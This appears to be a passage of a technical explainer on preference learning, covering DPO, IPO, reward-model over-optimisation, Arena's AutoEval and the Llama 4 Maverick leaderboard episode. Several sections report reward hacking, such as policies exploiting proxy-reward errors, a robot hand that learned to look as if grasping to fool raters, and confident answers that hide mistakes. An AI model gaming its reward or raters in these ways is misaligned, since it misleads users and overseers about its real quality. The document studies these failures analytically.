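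Training therefore multiplies the relative probability of two answers by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. With β = 0.1, a gap of 1 gives a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, while a gap of 0.1 gives only 2.7. This factor equals the Bradley–Terry odds of one answer beating the other, raised to the power 1/β. If 73% of annotators prefer an answer, its odds are 2.7 to one and the factor is about 22,000. If 51% prefer it, the odds are 1.04 to one and the factor is about 1.5.

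### When order is not enough

As Sun and colleagues point out, keeping the highest-scoring of n answers, a method called best-of-n sampling, uses only the order of the rewards.

Suppose the reference policy writes a poor answer 90% of the time, a decent one 9.9% of the time and an excellent one 0.1% of the time, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Trained on these rewards with β = 0.1, the policy writes the excellent answer 99.6% of the time. Suppose instead that the reward model gives the three answers 0, 1 and 1.1. The order is still right, so best-of-n picks the same answers as it would with the true rewards. But the trained policy writes the excellent answer only 2.7% of the time and the decent one 97.3% of the time.

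Preserving the order is therefore enough for best-of-n but not for training with a penalty. If all the gaps are too small by the same factor, the developer can compensate with a smaller β. If the reward model compresses some gaps more than others, a smaller β restores those gaps only by exaggerating the rest. The arbitrary constant for each prompt affects neither best-of-n nor the trained policy.

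### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the formula for the best policy to remove the separate reward model. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is too expensive to compute. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) cancels from that difference. Substituting the difference into the usual reward-model loss gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

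−ln σ(β ln [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β ln [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]),

where y_w is the chosen answer and y_l the rejected one. Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. As in a reward model, pairs that the current fit gets wrong have the most weight. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

Suppose training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the implied reward gap is 0.1 × ln 4 = 0.14, so the policy predicts that 53% of people prefer the chosen answer. For the prediction to reach 73%, training would have to change the ratio between the two probabilities by a factor of 22,000.

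DPO needs no reinforcement learning and no new answers during training. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it controlled the sentiment of texts better than reinforcement learning and did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO has the same best policy as the two-stage procedure even when people's preferences don't follow the model, provided that the best-fitting rewards are finite. In the earlier example where 51% of judges prefer A to B but the fit puts B first, DPO would also learn to favour B.

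The two procedures can still give different results in practice, because reinforcement learning scores the answers that the policy writes during training, while DPO uses only the answers in the dataset. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe a theorem by Song and colleagues that DPO is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the data cover the answers of every policy it might learn, whereas reinforcement learning needs data that cover only the best policy's answers.

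### When one answer always wins

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues object that DPO's penalty can fail to constrain the policy. If one answer beats another in every recorded comparison, the fitted reward gap grows without limit. The DPO loss therefore keeps falling as the losing answer's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β.

Unanimous records are common because most pairs have only one label. Even with three labels per pair, an answer that 80% of people prefer wins all three about half the time. In the two-stage procedure, developers regularise the reward model, which gives some protection by keeping the reward gaps finite so that the penalty can restrain the policy. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise, so it lacks this protection.

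The problem comes from measuring preferences in log-odds, which have no upper limit. On that scale, raising a win rate from 98% to 99% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues instead maximise the policy's average win rate against the answers in the dataset, minus the same penalty. A win rate can't exceed 1, so the penalty always has an effect. They call the method identity preference optimisation (IPO), and its loss for one pair is

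(ln [π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)] − ln [π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] − 1/(2β))².

The DPO loss always falls as the gap widens, but the IPO loss rises again once the gap exceeds its target of 1/(2β). With β = 0.1, the target is 5, so when every label favours the same answer, IPO multiplies its probability relative to the other answer by 148. If the two were equally likely at first, the policy ends up choosing the preferred answer 99.3% of the time. With β = 1, that falls to 62%. DPO would go to 100% in both cases. If only 75% of the labels favour one answer, the IPO gap settles at half its target.

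IPO changes the sizes of the gaps between the implied rewards but not their order. When developers draw both answers in each pair from the same pool, a flexible Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their average win rate against that pool. IPO uses the same win rates as its rewards, so it would also put B first in the 51–49 example.

This casts doubt on one of the examples used to support IPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe four answers. The fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time, while the first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to each of the other two 75% of the time. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that writes all four equally often, they report that IPO favours the fourth answer and DPO the first. But the fourth answer's win rates add up to 2.25 and the first's to 1.49, so DPO should also favour the fourth if all pairs are equally common. Uneven sampling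 or unfinished training would explain the reported result better than the choice of loss.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a fixed target can be too small to correct the reference policy's mistakes. If the reference makes the rejected answer 400 times as likely as the chosen one, multiplying the ratio of chosen to rejected by 148 still leaves the rejected answer almost three times as likely. Ratios as large as 400 are easy to reach, because ten tokens that are each 1.8 times as likely give a factor of about 360.

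*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out another weakness, which is that IPO controls only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. If both probabilities fall to a thousandth of their original values, the loss stays the same, and the lost probability goes to other answers, which may not be in the dataset. DPO has the same weakness.

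### How more training can lower quality

With any of these methods, the policy may come to favour answers that the reward model overrates. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three answers whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model partly rewards a misleading feature, so it gives them rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The worst answer gets the highest reward, by only 0.02. The table shows what happens if the reference policy writes the three answers 55%, 44% and 1% of the time.

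| β | How often the policy writes the worst answer | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 0.559 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.598 | 0.84 |
| 0.03 | 3% | 0.620 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 12% | 0.622 | 0.84 |
| 0.005 | 50% | 0.630 | 0.65 |
| 0.002 | 99.8% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

Mild optimisation mainly replaces the second answer with the first, which is an improvement, but strong optimisation replaces the first with the third, which is worse. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward wouldn't notice the decline. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

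Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimisation in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

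The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curves were approximately

d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

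Larger proxies had a smaller b, so quality peaked later and declined more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance; above that, more data helped. A larger policy started better and gained less, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one's. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

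### Later experiments

DPO and its relatives also over-optimise, although they have no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO, IPO and sequence likelihood calibration, each with seven values of β, to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human ones. Under all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. When β was small, and the penalty for moving away therefore weak, the win rate often peaked after only a quarter of the data.

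IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than the other two, and its largest model showed little or no decline. This is better evidence for a fixed target than the toy problems in the original paper. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent over-optimisation. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of a policy's implied rewards on preference pairs was almost unrelated to the quality of its summaries, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop training.

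The problem persists in 2026, including with rewards that don't come from a Bradley–Terry fit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a policy trained to satisfy written rubrics on medical questions. On a harder set of medical questions, the policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The paper proposes leaving out part of the rubric during training.

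According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), Khalaf and colleagues showed in 2025 that selecting answers with an imperfect reward can make quality rise and then fall, rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the reward model overrates the answers that optimisation makes more common.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts from Arena. In their theory, the largest possible gain grows roughly like

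√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows.

The best of n draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by about √(2 ln n) standard deviations. Since M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, the data can't identify anything better than the best of those. A divergence of K allows the policy to pick roughly the best of e^K answers. The smaller of 2M and e^K limits the gain, so a divergence much larger than ln M only adds to the risk of over-optimisation. Because the largest possible gain grows roughly as √(ln M), going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 41%.

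The experiments clearly show that the peak gold score grows slowly with M, but the exact form of that growth is less clear. For the smallest proxy, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and ln M explained 99.0%, compared with 57% for M itself. For the two larger proxies, √ln M fit significantly better than ln M. The law still needs testing with human judgments and a trained policy, because Aouad and colleagues used a gold model and selected or reweighted existing answers.

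### What reduces over-optimisation

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists ways to improve the proxy reward, including averaging several reward models, collecting new preferences during training and making the reward model more robust to errors.

Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of how much new preferences could help. If a developer divides the training into k equal stages and fits a new reward model at each one, the final gold score rises by b·d·ln k, assuming a and b stay the same. The second stage adds 0.69 b·d, and the tenth adds 0.11 b·d. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly reports that Wolf and colleagues found that retraining the reward model slows over-optimisation but helps less each time.

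*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes continuously updating the reward model using the policy's internal representations. In one example, a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies. The internal representations of over-optimised answers differed visibly from those of normal ones, which suggests that these representations can help detect over-optimisation.

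### Which errors come from the Bradley–Terry formula

Over-optimisation doesn't prove that the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, each answer had one gold score, and these scores determined every label, so the preferences contained no cycles and no disagreement. In some of Aouad and colleagues' experiments, the labels followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. In both cases, a single score per answer could describe the preferences, and the proxies' errors came from limited data and imperfect learning by the networks.

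Random errors alone may not be enough to make quality fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true score. Each point gained on the proxy then brings half a point of real improvement on average, so quality keeps rising. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

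If the Bradley–Terry formula misdescribes people's preferences, even unlimited labels will not correct the error. Pukdee and colleagues showed that the best fit then depends on which pairs are in the data. This makes training harder, because the policy's answers change as it learns, and fitting to the new pairs can produce different rewards even if nobody's preferences have changed.

Biased labels cause a separate problem, which Gao and colleagues say their experiment leaves out. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The people giving the feedback were fooled, so more of their labels would only have made the reward model more confident in their mistake.

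New judgements can help a developer tell these errors apart. If the original annotators dislike answers that now get high rewards, the reward model has misjudged their preferences. If its predictions improve as the developer adds labels of the same kind, the cause was limited data. If they stop improving while still far from the true win rates, the formula or the network is too simple. And if the annotators like the answers but people with more time or expertise don't, the labels are biased.

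### Replacing the score with a game

A general preference model takes two answers together and predicts how often people prefer the first, rather than scoring each answer separately. Its predictions for different pairs don't have to be consistent with one another, so it can represent cyclic preferences.

Without scores, a policy can't maximise a reward, so training needs another goal. In 2023 Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two policies, each trying to write the answer that people prefer. The goal is a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) call such a policy a von Neumann winner. With a finite number of answers, one always exists, but it may have to choose among several answers at random.

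In the 51–49 example, the winning policy always writes A, because A beats both B and C with 51% of the vote. In the 6–3 cycle, it writes each answer a third of the time. Suppose instead that the cycle is uneven, and A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 80%. The winning policy then writes A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time. A balanced Bradley–Terry fit would rank B and C joint first and A last. C does well in that fit because of its large margin over A, but in the game it often meets B, which usually beats it.

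Nash learning follows majority preferences but can exaggerate them. If support for A over B drops from 51% to 49%, the winning policy switches from always writing A to always writing B. A penalty for moving away from the reference policy makes this switch more gradual.

This game is closely linked to IPO. Ordinary IPO maximises the win rate against a fixed set of answers. If the developer keeps replacing those answers with the policy's latest ones, the policy competes against itself and stops changing only when it can no longer improve on its own answers. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that this online version of IPO is equivalent to Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues proposed.

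Cycles can make such training unstable. A policy that mostly writes A gives an advantage to whatever beats A, and the next policy has the same problem. In simple algorithms, the average of all the policies may converge while the latest one keeps cycling. Raheja and Pochhi describe a newer algorithm, EGPO, in which the latest policy also converges to the winning one.

Pairwise predictions are also expensive, because comparing every pair among 500 answers takes 124,750 of them. A cheaper design gives each answer a reward r and two extra numbers, u and v, and sets the log-odds of A beating B to

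r_A − r_B + (u_A v_B − v_A u_B).

The network still processes each answer only once, and the last term can represent a cycle. If u and v are treated as coordinates, three answers spaced evenly around a circle of the right size reproduce the 6–3 cycle exactly. But the extra numbers give the model more ways to fit noise, and they don't help with biased labels or unfamiliar answers. A policy can exploit errors in a general preference model just as it exploits errors in a reward.

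Xiao and colleagues cite a result that, with only three annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. Most cycles may not be a reason to abandon scores, though. If one answer beats all the others, a cycle among the rest doesn't affect which answer is best. Xiao and colleagues showed that a flexible Bradley–Terry model fitted to one label per pair ranks such a winner first, provided that it wins in the recorded labels.

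Developers therefore have good reason to keep the Bradley–Terry model as the default. It takes little compute, and the best-controlled experiments produced over-optimisation even when a single score could describe the preferences perfectly. A general preference model is most useful when repeated labels show large, stable cycles among the best answers, or when a developer wants the majority's choice and the Bradley–Terry fit ranks another answer first. In other cases, better labels and new comparisons of the policy's own answers are likely to help more.

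## Reward models that vote and leaderboards that become targets

Arena trains a reward model on its users' votes and uses it to rate new chatbots before people have judged them. Developers can also train chatbots on the same kind of votes, in which case the leaderboard partly measures how well a chatbot has learned what Arena's users like.

### How AutoEval scores a new chatbot

A new chatbot usually needs days to collect enough votes for a score. AutoEval, which Arena introduced on 30 July 2026, produces one in under an hour. It relies on a reward model trained on millions of votes. Arena reports that the text version predicts people's choices 8–10% more accurately than leading language models acting as judges, including GPT-5. Rating a chatbot takes four steps:

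1. Arena samples real prompts from its battles, each with an answer that another chatbot gave.
2. The new chatbot answers the same prompts.
3. The reward model scores both answers to each prompt, and the logistic function turns the difference between the scores into a fractional vote.
4. The fractional votes join the human votes on other chatbots in the ordinary ranking fit.

The Bradley–Terry formula is therefore used twice, first to compare two answers and then to compare two chatbots. Suppose the new chatbot meets three opponents with 1,500 points each, and its answers score 1 higher, 0.4 higher and 0.6 lower than theirs. The formula converts these differences into fractional votes of 0.73, 0.60 and 0.35, which add up to 1.68 wins out of three. The fit then gives the chatbot 1,543 points, the strength at which its expected wins are also 1.68.

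Doubling all three reward gaps would leave the same answers with the higher rewards but raise the chatbot's score to 1,571. So the reward model's probabilities have to be calibrated, meaning that when it gives answers a 60% chance of winning, people should pick them about 60% of the time.

Fractional votes also vary less than human votes. Without ties, a human vote between two equal chatbots is 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the fractional votes had a standard deviation of 0.2, about a sixth as many votes would give the same sampling error. Arena can generate as many fractional votes as it likes, but if the reward model consistently overrates a chatbot's answers, more votes only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong score.

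### What a correlation of 0.98 says about close rivals

To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rate the chatbots released after that. The AutoEval scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the scores from human votes, and most fell well within the confidence intervals of the human scores.

A ranking can have a correlation this high and still put many neighbouring chatbots in the wrong order. If a ranking of 40 chatbots reverses every block of four, so that it begins 4, 3, 2, 1, 8, 7, 6, 5, its Spearman correlation (the most common kind of rank correlation) with the true order is still 0.981, although the best chatbot is in fourth place. The coefficient mostly reflects how well a method separates strong chatbots from weak ones, which is easier than ordering chatbots of similar strength.

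Arena's results for pairs are more informative. Among more than 40 chatbots, AutoEval picked the better of two more than 90% of the time when they were over 10 points apart, and every time when they were over 15 points apart. If its errors follow a normal distribution and it gets 90% of pairs right at a gap of exactly 10 points, the typical error in a difference is about 8 points. It would then order two chatbots correctly 74% of the time at a gap of 5 points and 60% at a gap of 2. Some of that error comes from the human scores, and Arena treats chatbots whose human scores are within 5 points of each other as indistinguishable.

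AutoEval is therefore better suited to shortlisting models than to picking the best one. Arena suggests using it to narrow a large pool of models before a full test with human voters. The top of the shortlist will tend to include models that the reward model overrates, but the human votes can correct this.

### Errors that rating and training share

Human votes can't correct a reward model's mistakes if the voters make the same ones. Arena's test compares AutoEval with votes, so a reward model that reproduced every bias in the votes would get a perfect result.

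Factual errors are a likely example. Arena warns that a long answer full of facts can look comprehensive and win a vote even if it contains errors. In its audit of text battles, chatbots made an average of five checkable claims per answer, and 87% of the claims were true. If errors were independent, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one error. A voter who doesn't check for errors may reward the answer for its detail, and a reward model trained on such votes learns to do the same.

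In the earlier example, answer A is better by 1 unit, but hurried annotators favour B by 0.5 because it sounds more confident. B wins 62% of the votes, and a reward model trained on them also predicts 62%. A chatbot that switched from answers like A to answers like B would gain about 87 points over its old version, whether the votes came from people or AutoEval. A developer who trained on the same votes would also push the chatbot towards answers like B. Those answers would score higher on the leaderboard, in AutoEval and on the training reward, even though 73% of people would prefer A if they had time to check.

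AutoEval's reward model can't favour the answer on the left of the screen, because it scores one answer at a time. If Arena places the chatbots at random, voters' bias towards that side only adds noise to the training labels. Arena also found an advantage for chatbots from the same organisation as the chatbot that wrote the earlier turns. This is harder to rule out, because a reward model that reads the whole conversation could learn that answers in the same style as the earlier turns tend to win. Arena corrects for this advantage in its ranking fit, but the votes that train the reward model still contain it.

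The reward model can also become less accurate over time. Arena describes human preferences as a moving target and says quality differences become subtler as chatbots improve. Its test covered at most three months of new releases, so it gives little evidence of how long a reward model stays accurate without retraining.

### Which reward models train better chatbots

A reward model that ranks chatbots well may still be a poor guide for training them. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested this by training a chatbot with each of nine reward models and asking people to vote on the results.

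Frick and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they took the answer a reward model ranked highest as the chosen one and an answer from a random place in its ranking as the rejected one. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs. For six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users compared the nine copies with one another and with unmodified Llama models, casting 12,190 votes.

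| Reward model used in training | Arena score of the trained chatbot |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1,216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1,209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1,204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1,200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1,189 |
| None (Llama 3.1 8B as released) | 1,178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1,176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1,173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1,173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1,172 |

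The margins of error are about ±10 points, so the best reward models clearly helped and the last four made no detectable difference. A reward model's size was a poor guide to how much it helped. The 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 produced a chatbot that scored 31 points higher than the one produced by the 20-billion-parameter version.

Frick and colleagues looked for tests that need little compute and could have predicted these scores. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, contains 16,038 Arena votes by 6,120 people on 20 chatbots, and 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check. The best predictor was accuracy, the share of votes on which the reward model agreed with the voter. They report that its correlation with the chatbots' final scores was 0.77 overall, and 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its weaker categories of prompt. They suggest that a chatbot can exploit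 any area in which its reward model is weak.

How well a reward model ranked the 20 chatbots predicted almost nothing about how useful it was for training. Athene-RM-70B's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the human ranking, although the model agreed with voters on only 67% of individual pairs. Mistakes about single answers largely cancel out over hundreds of battles per chatbot, but not in training, where the reward model has to choose among 16 answers from the same chatbot. AutoEval's rank correlation of 0.98 is therefore weak evidence that its reward model would be good for training.

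These conclusions rest on nine reward models. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.22 to 0.95, and a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true one of 0.6. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures, so the best one may have done well on these nine partly by chance. DPO used only the order in which the reward models ranked responses, so the experiment couldn't test the effect of the size of the reward gaps, which matters in reinforcement learning.

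Accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the DPO policies that Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained, but GPT-4 judged those policies' summaries. A larger reward model was the judge in the 2026 experiments by Aouad and colleagues. The experiment by Frick and colleagues has the advantage that people judged the trained chatbots.

### Training on Arena's data

Developers can get the data they need to train for the leaderboard. Arena publishes some of its votes, and when a developer tests an unreleased model, Arena shares conversation data to help the developer improve the model.

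To estimate the value of such data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps, with different shares of examples from Arena battles. The rest of the data covered instructions, languages, mathematics and code. They then used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

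| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a relative gain of 112%. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and a language model as judge, with no human labels, so the result doesn't show that anyone could gain 112% on Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's ranking has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a correlation across existing chatbots doesn't guarantee that a gain from one kind of training would carry over in full to human votes.

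The cause of the gain is also unclear. If the Arena examples included answers by stronger chatbots, the copies may have improved by imitating those answers rather than by adapting to Arena's prompts. Singh and colleagues read the MMLU scores as a sign that the gains are specific to Arena. The scores didn't improve, but they didn't fall steadily either, and the difference between 66.5% and 65.9% could be due to chance. MMLU is also a multiple-choice test, so it doesn't measure whether answers became clearer or more useful. A fairer way to test whether the gains carry over would be to have other people compare the copies on prompts from outside Arena.

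Training on repeated prompts is a more direct way to raise a chatbot's score. In January, 7.3% of December's prompts reappeared word for word, or 9% counting close paraphrases. Suppose training on old prompts raised a chatbot's win rate from 50% to 70% on 7.3% of its battles and changed nothing else. Its overall win rate would rise by about 1.5 percentage points, which is worth about 10 points on the leaderboard. Arena's filter for repeated prompts should now make this gain smaller.

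### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

The best-known case of a chatbot tuned for votes is Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta announced on 5 April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version", which had reached second place. The Maverick that people could download was a different model, and Interconnects' *Llama 4* criticised Meta for not releasing the one behind its main result.

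LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. In these battles, the model wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It added that Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and promised to update the policy. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports Meta's reply that this was a chat-optimised version, one of many variants it was experimenting with. The article also notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that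 the model's name on Arena included the word "Experimental".

The experimental version's score did measure voters' preference for its answers, but it was misleading because readers could easily mistake it for the score of the model they were about to download. Arena's current rules limit the leaderboard to publicly available models. If a model gets its score through an early public release, the version its developer releases later must be identical. Developers can still test other variants anonymously and tune the released model for votes.

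The effect of the tuning is less clear. When LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added tone and emoji to the features that style control adjusts for, the experimental Maverick dropped in rank and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose, so presentation probably accounted for part of the experimental version's success. The released Maverick ranked 15th of 101 models on an index of other tests when it came out, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. But outsiders couldn't run the experimental version on those tests, so nobody can say how the two versions compare on anything except winning votes.

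### Better service or a narrower gain

Developers can train on votes without cheating. If people find a chatbot's explanations hard to follow and the developer fixes this, the chatbot's score should rise. But changes that don't improve the chatbot can also raise its score, and telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the leaderboard.

| What training changed | Arena votes | Votes by other people on other prompts | Fact checks and task results |
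|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer explanations | Higher | Higher | Same or higher |
| Practice on recurring Arena prompts | Higher while the prompts recur | Same | Same |
| Adaptation to tastes particular to Arena's users | Higher | Same or lower | Same |
| A confident tone that hides mistakes | Higher | Higher | Same or lower |

Adapting a model to the tastes of Arena's users serves those users, but they aren't typical of everyone. Singh and colleagues note that Arena's users are disproportionately developers and that a public sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A gain with these voters may matter little to a company choosing a chatbot to handle insurance claims.

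The confident tone is the hardest to detect because it also wins over voters elsewhere. Only checking the answers reveals it. When Arena did this in July 2026, it found that preference scores had climbed for nearly every developer, but only OpenAI had steadily improved its factuality scores as well. Google's most factual models were still the older Gemini 2.5 series. Preference scores can therefore rise while accuracy stays about the same, as happened with Google's and Anthropic's models over the previous year. This doesn't prove that anyone trained on votes at the expense of accuracy, since the newer models may have improved in ways that fact checks don't measure.

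AutoEval could help expose another kind of narrow gain. A developer who trains a chatbot against a reward model similar to Arena's may end up exploiting errors that both models share. The chatbot would then get a high AutoEval score at launch and a lower score from human votes later. Arena already collects both scores for each new chatbot, so it could publish the difference.
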